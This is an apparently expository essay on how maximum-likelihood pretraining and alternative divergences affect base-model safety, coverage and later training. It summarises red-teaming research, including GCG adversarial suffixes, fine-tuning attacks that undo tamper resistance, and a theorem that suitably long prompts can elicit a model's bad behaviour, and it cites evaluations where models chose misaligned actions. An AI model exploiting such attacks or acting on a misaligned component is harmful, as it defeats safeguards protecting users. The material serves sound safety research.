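# Replacing maximum likelihood in language model pretraining: effects on safety, coverage and capability

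## Maximum likelihood pretraining and what a safer base model would be

Given the beginning of a passage, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program generates new text by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers build such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the network's parameters until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue documents because it has not been specifically trained to answer questions or decline requests. Post-training then uses demonstrations, preferences and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

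The standard pretraining objective is maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that give the training text the highest probability. Each token of a threat or a scam in that text counts as much as a token of a weather report. Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. Loss truncation, reverse KL and adversarial objectives change how training measures the mismatch between model and data. Filtering, labelling and rewriting keep maximum likelihood but change the distribution of text that the model has to match. Rewards on the model's own continuations also change that distribution, in a different way. Judging any of these remedies requires knowing what maximum likelihood does when it works perfectly, and what "safer" could mean for a model not yet trained to refuse.

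### Log loss and forward KL

The probability of a whole document follows from the next-token probabilities by the chain rule. Write Q for the model and x₁, …, x_T for the tokens of the document:

Q(x₁, …, x_T) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

If a model gives the three tokens of a document probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it, the document's probability is their product, 0.01. This factorisation is exact, and modelling whole texts would be infeasible without it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at about 10⁴⁷⁰. A model could not list them all, but it can score any one of them with a hundred next-token predictions.

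The log loss of a document is the negative logarithm of its probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum of token losses. For the three-token document it is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.60 (natural logarithms here and below). A token's loss is 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1, 6.9 if the probability was 0.001, and infinite if it was zero. Training cuts the corpus into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens, takes a small random batch, computes the loss at every position and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The model predicts each token from the corpus text before it, never from text it generated itself, so maximum likelihood never scores the model's own writing.

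Minimising this loss is the same as minimising a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the distribution of the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from data to model, or forward KL, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] = Σ P(x) log P(x) − Σ P(x) log Q(x)

The last term, with its minus sign, is the average log loss. The term before it is the negative of the data's entropy, which does not depend on the model. So the two quantities differ by a constant, and whatever lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that midtraining (a later phase on curated text) and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations use this same loss on different data.

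Forward KL is zero when the model distribution Q equals the data distribution P and positive otherwise, so the ideal solution for maximum likelihood is P itself. No setting of a real model's parameters reproduces P exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. Aboulalaâ notes that training can then at best approach the member of the model family with the smallest forward KL.

### An example with four continuations

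Suppose one prefix, such as the opening of a forum post about a quarrel with a neighbour, occurs many times in the training data. Most of the replies are harmless small talk, a quarter urge threats or revenge, one in ten gives sound advice that is hard to find elsewhere, and the rest are spam. The last column of the table describes a second model, altered by hand to move most of the harmful replies' share to harmless ones.

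| Continuation | Share in the data (P) | Share in the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Common harmless | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Common harmful | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rare valuable | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rare garbage | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model that fits perfectly by maximum likelihood has the shares in the middle column. Its average log loss is 1.03, the lowest that any set of shares can achieve. Moving a small amount of probability from one kind of continuation to another lowers the loss whenever the receiving kind has the higher ratio of data share to model share. In the altered model, that ratio is 5 for harmful replies and 0.75 for harmless ones, so training would move probability back to the harmful replies until every ratio was 1.

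Drawing tokens one at a time from a model's probabilities gives exact samples from the distribution it has learned. The people in the data wrote threats a quarter of the time, so the perfectly fitted model does too, even when it is working correctly. In four independent samples, the chance of at least one threat is 68%.

The altered model is plainly the nicer one to have, yet its log loss is 1.26. The gap of 0.23 is its forward KL (the valuable and garbage terms are zero, since those shares did not change):

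KL(P‖Q) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ −0.17 + 0.40 = 0.23

Had the alteration removed harmful replies altogether, forward KL would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to text that does occur. Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the model's own text:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15

Here, complete removal of the harmful replies costs a modest 0.30 if their share goes to harmless ones. The infinite penalty falls on the opposite fault, writing something that the data never contain. Total variation distance, which *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) defines alongside the two KL divergences, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

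TV(P, Q) = ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20

Total variation distance is symmetric and never exceeds 1. It determines how often the best possible judge can identify the source of a single reply that is equally likely to come from the data or from the altered model. Here the distance is 0.20, so that judge is right 60% of the time, which is 0.5 plus half of 0.20. All three measures are zero when the model's distribution matches the data's.

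Deployed systems commonly use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. If the four continuations were single tokens, this would drop the garbage and slightly raise the harmful share, from 0.25 to 0.26. Nucleus sampling removes only improbable text, so it doesn't filter out harmful text that is common. Always choosing the most probable continuation would remove both the harmful and the valuable replies.

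### Why the base model matters

Few people use a base model directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* for judging pretraining and post-training together, by the finished system. They have a point, because a rude base model harms nobody if post-training turns it into a courteous assistant.

Post-training starts from the base model and, in its common form, penalizes moving far from it. The ideal solution, which Aboulalaâ writes out, multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. A harmful response that starts with a probability of one in four becomes rarer, but its probability does not reach zero.

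In experiments, differences between base models also persist through post-training that should even them out. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study the "alignment prior", the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI systems, then gave all four identical post-training. Given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action in 34% of test questions, compared with 9% for the best of the four.

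Developers cannot monitor or recall models whose weights anyone can download, and users can retrain them at will. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. A determined user can therefore recover whatever such a model learned in pretraining.

### Four meanings of "safer"

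Propensity is how often a model produces harmful text under ordinary sampling, without deliberate provocation. A common way to measure it, from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), is to draw 25 continuations for each prompt, score them for toxicity, and report results separately for toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts and unprompted text. With the shares in the example above, a batch of 25 contains at least one harmful reply 99.9% of the time, so a worst-of-25 score would barely distinguish that model from a much worse one, and the average is more informative. Tice and colleagues measure propensity more broadly, as conduct. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, generate 4,174 scenarios from texts on AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and they put every question in eight formats to cancel out the effects of wording and order. A forced choice between two answers is easy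 to run and repeat, but it doesn't closely reflect what a model would write unprompted.

Resistance, a different property, is how a model behaves when the prompt is meant to elicit harm. The attack success rate measures this as the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies. A base model only continues documents, so it may answer a request with more requests. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) therefore turned existing sets of harmful requests into unfinished passages for the model to complete. Its standard base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, complied 44% of the time, and the one with changes to the pretraining data complied 11% of the time. On the same kind of test, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports 9.89% for an ordinary baseline and 2.92% and 1.01% for two models with safety reflections in their pretraining. The two baselines differ more than fourfold,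 so these rates are useful for comparing models within a study but of very little use across studies.

In harder tests, the attacker searches for a prompt that makes the model more likely to comply. The GCG attack does this by using the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to attach to a request. Li and colleagues ran it on 200 requests, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time against each of the two models they tested without extra defence.

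A low score on either measure can also mean that the model is bad at writing. In the four-continuation example, a model that wrote only garbage would have a harmful share of zero. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, a 2026 study of Hausa, reports a real case. An untuned model was counted as refusing all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals low in quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of benign prompts. It had often failed to engage with the Hausa at all.

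The third meaning is the absence of dangerous knowledge, even after someone has tried to put it back. O'Brien and colleagues test this with multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, where blind guessing would get 25%, so the researchers removed every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Then they attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text and retested them. Such an attack quickly gets answers from a model that merely declines to give them, but it has to teach the material to a model that never learned it. The protection is limited, because models that lacked the knowledge could still use it when a passage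 in the prompt supplied it.

Finally, a base model can be safer in the sense that later safety training takes hold and lasts. Measuring this requires testing the model after later training stages too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) test the base model, then test it again after instruction tuning and after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Experiments by Maini and colleagues show why the third test matters. Their standard and safety-pretrained models looked much alike after safety tuning, but after fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was 38.8% for the standard model and about 8% for the model with the full set of pretraining changes.

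Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measure the lasting effect of pretraining data by refusal erosion, the refusal rate before a stage of training minus the rate after it. They continued pretraining two copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, one on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety-related text. After identical instruction tuning, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following, but the same preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Refusals were detected crudely, by searching for ten stock phrases near the start of each answer, but a separate classifier agreed on 97–99% of completions.

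These properties can move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues pretrained billion-parameter models on clean web text, with or without posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. Making 4chan 10% of the data raised the base model's toxicity on a standard set of prompts from 31 to 46 out of 100. After preference training, however, the model that had seen 4chan scored 13 and the clean one 30, so which base model is safer depends on what is done with it after pretraining. Without further defences, the two base models were about equally vulnerable to GCG.

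O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for part of this. A propensity such as rudeness or readiness to comply requires no precise information, so a model can show it without having read much harmful text, and reading some may help the model behave better. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never saw them lacks it. The experiments behind this explanation differ in model size, data and type of attack as well as in what the filters removed. A direct test would have to vary only what the filters removed.

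## Does the objective or the data put harmful text into the model?

In the four-continuation example, the perfectly fitted model wrote threats because people had written them. One could still blame the objective. Papers on the quality of generated text and on the misuse of chatbots supply the steps of an argument that maximum likelihood is itself unsafe:

1. Maximum likelihood imposes an infinite loss on a model that gives zero probability to any training text.
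2. The model therefore keeps some probability on harmful text.
3. Some prompt can draw out anything that has positive probability.
4. Another objective would therefore give a safer base model.

The first two claims are correct, but the second holds for any objective. The third overstates a theorem. The conclusion follows only in special circumstances, where another objective could just as easily make the model worse.

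### The infinite penalty

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that a model's log loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one reference text. They consider a model that captures the data perfectly except for a fraction c, which it cannot produce at all. Its total variation distance from the data is c. If c is 2%, the best possible judge would identify the source of a text only 51% of the time, yet forward KL would be infinite.

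The penalty is infinite only when the model gives text a probability of exactly zero, and it grows slowly as the probability approaches zero. Each time a model cuts the probability of some text by a factor of a thousand, forward KL rises by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) times that text's share of the data. For the threats in the example, with a share of 0.25, each such cut adds about 1.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a kind of text that makes up a millionth of the data, it adds 0.000007 nats. So maximum likelihood puts strong pressure on a model to keep common harmful text, but hardly any to keep the rarest.

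The penalty is also one-sided. As Aboulalaâ notes, forward KL does not directly penalize text that the model generates but the data lack. Such text raises forward KL only by taking probability away from real text. If a model puts 5% of its probability on text absent from the data and otherwise matches the data, its forward KL is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05.

### Softmax and smoothing

A language model's network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

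Q(token v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

A softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. A hundred-token threat whose tokens each have probability one in a million has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero. The same is true for a model trained with reverse KL, or one trained only on cookery books. Exact zeros have to come from outside the softmax, for instance from a sampling rule that removes unlikely tokens. So the second claim is not an objection to maximum likelihood in particular, and what matters is how much probability the harmful text gets.

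Maximum likelihood adds some probability that does not come from the data. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a language model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution, with most of the weight, and a nearly uniform one. They attribute the uniform part to log loss. A model cannot determine exactly which words are impossible in each context, and it would incur a very large loss if it gave near-zero probability to a word that then appeared, so it learns to give every word a little probability. Developers often train on the data only once, so the model has to do this for unfamiliar text at every training step. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealisation, but it helps explain a common way that generated text goes wrong. If implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes,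 the model is almost certain to draw at least one of them over 500 tokens, and everything it writes afterwards builds on the mistake.

This hedging mostly produces gibberish. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. After they smoothed the model with a uniform distribution, its text became incoherent as soon as it drew a word that had never appeared in that context in the training data. Uniform noise over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token threat about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A base model that writes fluent threats has therefore learned to do so from threats that people wrote.

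Falsehoods are different, because a model can produce them even when trained only on true data. Aboulalaâ cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, makes false statements at a rate at least on the order of the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training corpus. The bound holds regardless of the architecture or the quality of the data. Log loss pushes a model towards calibration on the next token, so the objective is partly responsible here. But a model that matched the data perfectly under any other divergence would also be calibrated.

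### Four divergences with the same minimum

Could a different divergence at least lower the amount of harmful text? With a capable enough model and enough data, it could not. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, work with a large family of divergences that share one formula:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0

Setting f(u) to u log u gives forward KL, −log u gives reverse KL, and ½|u − 1| gives total variation distance. Another choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from P and from Q to the midpoint between them. The original generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a classifier, approximately minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

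All four divergences have the same minimum, zero, which they reach only when Q equals P. Each is the average of f(P(x)/Q(x)) over the model's own text. Because f is convex, this average is at least f of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality). The average ratio is Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) = 1, and f(1) is zero, so none of the divergences can be negative.

In the four-continuation example, a model that writes threats 25% of the time therefore minimizes all four objectives. The hand-altered model also has a Jensen–Shannon divergence above zero (0.04), so training with any of the four objectives would undo the improvement.

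The score for threats would rise more slowly under reverse KL than under forward KL. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the slope of each KL divergence with respect to the scores that go into the softmax. For forward KL, the slope for a token is its model probability minus its data probability. If we treat the four continuations as single tokens, the slope for threats in the altered model is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20. For reverse KL, the slope is the model probability times the amount by which log(Q/P) exceeds its average, which comes to −0.09. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent raises the score for threats in both cases.

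If the model's share of threats had already fallen to one in ten thousand, with harmless replies making up the difference, the slope would be −0.25 under forward KL and only −0.0008 under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, a model that has almost stopped producing some kind of text relearns it very slowly, even though the ideal solution includes it. This would apply to good advice as much as to threats, and it could matter a good deal in a training run of limited length.

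Huszár (2015) points out in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that both directions of KL recover the true distribution if the model is flexible enough and the data plentiful enough. They differ in the errors they make when the model cannot fit the distribution. Reverse KL also has a practical problem with a finite corpus. Any new sentence has zero probability in the corpus, so a model that writes one incurs an infinite penalty. Methods based on reverse KL therefore need to estimate how probable a new sentence would be in the wider distribution behind the corpus, whereas forward KL needs only the corpus.

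### Fitting one bell curve to two clusters

The effect of misspecification is easiest to see with numbers in place of text. Write N(m, v) for a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean m and variance v, and let the data be

P = 0.8·N(0, 1) + 0.2·N(10, 1)

Four fifths of the data lie around 0 and one fifth around 10, with almost nothing in between. The model has to be a single Gaussian, so it cannot match both clusters.

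The average log loss of a Gaussian is lowest when its mean and variance match those of the data. The mean of the data is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The variance is 1 within the clusters plus 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 16 between them, or 17 in all. Minimizing forward KL therefore gives N(2, 17), a wide curve centred where there are hardly any data.

A Gaussian that sits exactly on the left-hand cluster has a reverse KL of about 0.22. Nearly everywhere it puts its probability, the data density is 0.8 times the model density, so log(Q/P) is −ln 0.8. Reverse KL adds no separate penalty for leaving out the other cluster. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule that covering one of several separate clusters gives a reverse KL of minus the logarithm of that cluster's weight. The best Gaussian under reverse KL stays very close to N(0, 1).

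| Fitted model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 17) | 0.92 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| N(0, 1) | 9.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| N(10, 1) | 39.5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

The wide curve is a poor generator because about 29% of its samples fall between 3 and 7, where roughly 0.1% of the data lies. This behaviour makes people distrust maximum likelihood. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate it with a similar picture, in which the small right-hand cluster consists of invalid examples. If that cluster is invalid, reverse KL and total variation look clearly better, since both favour a model that ignores it.

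Now suppose that the larger cluster is the harmful one and every number in the table stays the same. The model fitted by reverse KL almost always produces harmful output, whereas 80% of the data is harmful. The model fitted by forward KL produces output within 3 units of the harmful cluster's centre 48% of the time. Reverse KL can also settle on the wrong cluster. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) notes that with two clusters, reverse KL has a local optimum on each, so training that starts near 10 may well stay there.

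Harmful text is a minority of most corpora, but much of the most useful text is rarer still, so an objective that drops minorities can discard useful text and keep harmful text. Suppose a model can hold only two of the four continuations from the earlier example, in their original proportions. Keeping the harmless replies and the threats gives a reverse KL of −ln 0.85, or 0.16, while keeping the harmless replies and the good advice gives −ln 0.70, or 0.36. Minimising reverse KL would therefore discard the advice and keep the threats.

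This example is also a doubtful guide to modern language models, which are far more flexible than a single Gaussian. Even with single Gaussians, the contrast can be mild. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted one to a different mixture, the best mean was 1.01 under forward KL, 1.31 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.58 under reverse KL, and the widths differed by about a tenth. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about large models. Using a seven-billion-parameter Llama model's internal representations of statements showing desired and undesired behaviour, a simple classifier told the two apart with 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. A model that separates them this well probably has the capacity to model both, in roughly the proportions found in the data. Misspecification is more likely to affect rare facts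 and consistency over long passages than whether a model can write a threat.

### What a prompt can draw out

The third claim, that some prompt can draw out anything with positive probability, has a theorem behind it. Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

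- The model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture, Q = αQ₋ + (1 − α)Q₊, of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one.
- The components remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from Q₋, the KL divergence from Q₋ to Q₊ for the next sentence averages more than some positive number d.
- The bad component stays bad. Its average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.

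Given these, for any small ε there is a prompt of about

(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Before the prompt, the odds of the bad component are α to 1 − α. A prompt s multiplies these odds by Q₋(s)/Q₊(s). In text typical of the bad component, each sentence multiplies them by about e^d or more, so the odds grow exponentially with prompt length. The prompt length needed to overcome a small α therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

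Under this bound, making harmful text rarer adds little resistance to hostile prompts. Wolf and colleagues estimated d at between 1 and 2 for a pretrained Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. With d at 1.5 and ε at 0.1, a bad component with a weight α of one in a thousand gives a bound of about 7 sentences. Cutting the weight to one in a million doubles the logarithm of 1/α, but raises the bound only to about 12. The weight would have to fall below 10⁻⁶³ for the bound to reach a hundred sentences. Generating 100 responses and having a perfect judge pick the best adds only about three sentences, because the bound also grows logarithmically with the number of responses.

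The same thousandfold cut would be very valuable in ordinary use. If α is the chance that an unprompted text comes from the bad component, the cut would reduce the number of bad texts in a million from about a thousand to about one. The theorem limits how much rarity can improve resistance, but not how much it can reduce propensity.

Preference training may partly undermine itself. For chat models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues put log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which means a weight of about one in 70 million or less. They put d at 5 to 20, far higher than in the pretrained model. For one behaviour in the 13-billion-parameter chat model, log(1/α) divided by d came to three sentences. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and that the second effect shortens the prompt needed to elicit it. These estimates are rough because nobody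 can extract the real components from a model, so the researchers used models fine-tuned to show the behaviour instead.

How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions. The mixture is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be split into a worse part and a better part. The requirement that the bad part stay bad after every prompt is much stronger. For example, a forum user who is rude to strangers but civil when thanked would violate it. A string can also have positive probability without coming from a bad component. The softmax gives probabilities like 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ to many strings that have no coherent source of bad behaviour behind them, and the theorem doesn't cover those strings.

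It is also questionable to assume that two writers always remain distinguishable, because they may become harder to tell apart as their shared context grows. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds, but requires longer prompts, if the difference shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to a power of the prompt's length with an exponent below 1. For example, if the difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the length, doubling the logarithms quadruples the required prompt length. If the difference shrinks so fast that its sum over all sentences stays finite, the argument gives no guarantee.

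The theorem has other limits. It covers only the next sentence, whereas real harm may require a long and accurate answer. It also assumes that the prompt can be as long as necessary, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a cap on length could in principle protect a model. Finally, the proof relies on access to Q₋, which no user has. That offers little protection, since the researchers' stand-ins for it shifted the behaviour of real models at roughly the predicted rate.

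The third claim fails most clearly for knowledge. If a model has never learned a technical procedure, it gives the correct description a positive probability only because it gives every string one. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves that when prompts can carry only limited information, some families of tasks have errors that no permitted prompt removes, even with unlimited data. The theorem is about learning in general, not harm, but it contradicts the idea that a prompt can draw out anything. A user can paste the missing information into the prompt, as the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues showed, but must already have it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, mentions "alignment impossibility" theorems and takes them to suggest that developers may be unable to remove a behaviour without damaging general capabilities.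 The theorem by Wolf and colleagues does not cover capabilities, so it cannot support that reading.

The theorem's assumptions don't involve the training objective either. A model trained with reverse KL is as exposed as one trained by maximum likelihood if both keep a bad component with the same weight α and the same d. The theorem is a reason to remove harmful behaviour entirely, but minimising a divergence from the data can't do that when the data contain such behaviour, whichever divergence is used.

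### Changing the divergence or changing the target

All the divergences above depend only on the model's probabilities and the data's, so swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" on the continuations, without changing their shares, leaves every divergence the same. An objective of this kind can therefore favour harmless text only indirectly, when harmful text is rare or hard for the model to fit. That may sometimes be the case, but it has to be checked for each corpus and model.

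The alternative is to change the target distribution by bringing in a judgement of harm. Suppose that a judge gives each text x a reward r(x), and that the new target is the data distribution with low-reward text made rarer:

P′(x) ∝ P(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be rescaled to sum to 1, and a smaller β gives the reward more weight. If threats get a reward of −1 and everything else gets 0, setting β to 0.5 cuts the threats' share from 25% to 4.3% and raises the share of good advice from 10% to 12.8%. Setting β to 0.1 cuts threats to about 15 in a million replies, but no positive β removes them entirely. Maximum likelihood is then a good way to train on the new target. Its infinite penalty for omissions now helps by making the model keep the good advice.

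The judge's mistakes become part of the target too. If the judge in the example also gives −1 to good advice, perhaps because the advice discusses violence frankly, the probability of that advice falls to about 7 in a million with β at 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same formula in post-training, where the base model takes the place of P. It finds that the gap between training on a perfect reward and on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the size of the reward's errors and with 1/β, so lowering β to give a flawed judge more weight quickly makes the result worse.

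An objective can also move the model away from the data distribution even when it does not depend on whether text is harmful. Scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, sometimes replaces the real preceding tokens with the model's own during training. Huszár shows that the method's optimum is no longer the data distribution. If the model always sees its own tokens, the best solution is to ignore the context.

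Reverse KL, adversarial training and mixtures of the two KL directions, such as MixCE (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), are meant to keep the same target distribution but measure the model's mismatch with it differently. Filtering, rewriting and rewards for the model's own continuations change the target according to someone's judgment of what is harmful. Conditional pretraining uses such a judgment to label the text, and the label chosen at sampling time selects the target. Loss truncation also removes text from the target, but it removes the text that the model predicts worst, so it makes a model safer only where harmful text is also hard to predict.

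## Coverage: what later training needs from a base model

An objective that drops part of the data leaves post-training with fewer kinds of response to reinforce. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well, so it can reward only responses that the model produces during sampling. In the four-continuation example, one reply in ten gave sound advice. Suppose an objective cut this share to one in ten thousand and moved the difference to harmless small talk. The chance of seeing any sound advice in 100 samples would be about 1%, so reinforcement learning would rarely have any to reward.

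Forward KL is a poor way to detect this loss. It is 0.60 both for the model that has nearly lost the advice and for a model that puts 45% of its probability on gibberish but otherwise matches the data. The second model is far worse to talk to, but it can still produce everything in the data, and drawing about twice as many samples makes up for the gibberish.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that separates the two models. For a number N of at least 1,

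Cov_N(P‖Q) = the probability, when y is drawn from P, that P(y)/Q(y) ≥ N

The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of the data whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of what it should be, averaged over prompts if there are several. Lower values are better. Cov₁₀₀₀ is 0.10 for the model that lost the advice, and Cov₂ is zero for the gibberish model. Forward KL averages log(P/Q), so a good average can obscure a severe shortage on a few responses. The coverage profile reveals such a shortage because it measures how often log(P/Q) exceeds a given level.

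Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its success rate is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. More generally, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let T be some way of responding that does well on the task. If Cov_M(T‖Q) is at most one half and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), then the average reward of Best-of-N is at most Cov_M(T‖Q) + ε below T's. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, 922 samples are enough.

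Good coverage is also necessary for Best-of-N to do well on every reward. For any model Q and any N of at least 2, there is a reward on which Best-of-N's expected reward is lower than T's by at least half of Cov_2N(T‖Q). The proof uses a reward that is 1 for responses whose probability under Q is at most 1/(2N) of their probability under T, and 0 for all others. The probability that N draws from Q include a rewarded response is then at most half the probability that a single draw from T is rewarded.

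That is a worst-case reward, and many real tasks are less demanding. A mathematics problem may have a hundred acceptable solutions, and Chen and colleagues accept that covering the final answer is enough when the method doesn't matter. They also leave open the minimum that reinforcement learning needs, though they cite experiments in which current methods failed because coverage was lacking.

### From log loss to coverage

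A low forward KL does guarantee some coverage. For any N above e (about 2.72),

Cov_N(P‖Q) ≤ KL(P‖Q) / log(N/e)

The inequality can be almost exact. For the model that lost the advice, the bound at N = 1,000 is 0.60/5.91, or 0.101, and the true value is 0.10.

The coverage guarantee from KL divergence is usually too weak to be useful for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Even 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over a thousand tokens, and guaranteeing a coverage profile below 0.1 would then require an N of about e⁵⁰¹. But coverage doesn't necessarily get worse with length. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs that had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

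A biased coin shows how forward KL can be infinite while the coverage profile stays small. Suppose that heads comes up once in a thousand tosses on average and the training data are 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that heads never appears, in which case maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero and forward KL is infinite, however rare heads is. The coverage profile is only 0.001 at every N, because it counts a missed outcome by its share of the data. With several thousand tosses, the estimate for heads is very probably at least half the true value, so the coverage profile falls to zero at any N above 2.

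The main theorem extends this to general models. Each training example that a model undercovers by a factor of N lowers its log likelihood by about log N relative to the true distribution. A model with many such examples would score worse than the true distribution, so maximum likelihood could not select it. The resulting bound on Cov_N has two parts, neither of which depends explicitly on response length. One shrinks as 1/log N. The other accounts for events too rare to have been sampled, and depends only on a very coarse measure of how rich the model class is.

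This theorem assumes that the model is not misspecified and that training finds the best fit to the sample, but neither assumption holds in practice. In a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can worsen with length under ordinary single-pass gradient descent, and that normalising the size of each gradient step removes the problem. They also construct a misspecified case in which maximum likelihood picks the candidate with the worse coverage.

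### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

Their main experiment produces such a case in a trained network. Each prompt lists the edges of a graph and names a start and a goal, and the model has to write a path between them. Two of the eight intermediate layers have two nodes that lead onward, one odd and one even, so there are four valid paths. The training data contain only one of the four. At these two layers, the node on that path has the same parity as the layer number in 90% of graphs and the opposite parity in the other 10%. A parity calculation over half of the graph's nodes would determine which rule applies, but it was too hard for the model to learn.

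The researchers pretrained a transformer on a broader mixture of graphs and then trained it further on this one, with the usual cross-entropy loss. KL fell throughout the further training. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, as the model came to fit the common kind of graph better and the rarer kind worse. For small N, KL and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well, but for large N coverage was the better predictor.

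An idealised calculation helps explain this. A model that can't tell the two rules apart has the lowest loss when it follows the common rule nine times in ten. It is then right 82% of the time with one sample, and at least one of eight samples is right 96% of the time. A model that splits its guesses evenly between the rules has a higher loss and is right only half the time with one sample, but at least one of eight samples is right 99.6% of the time.

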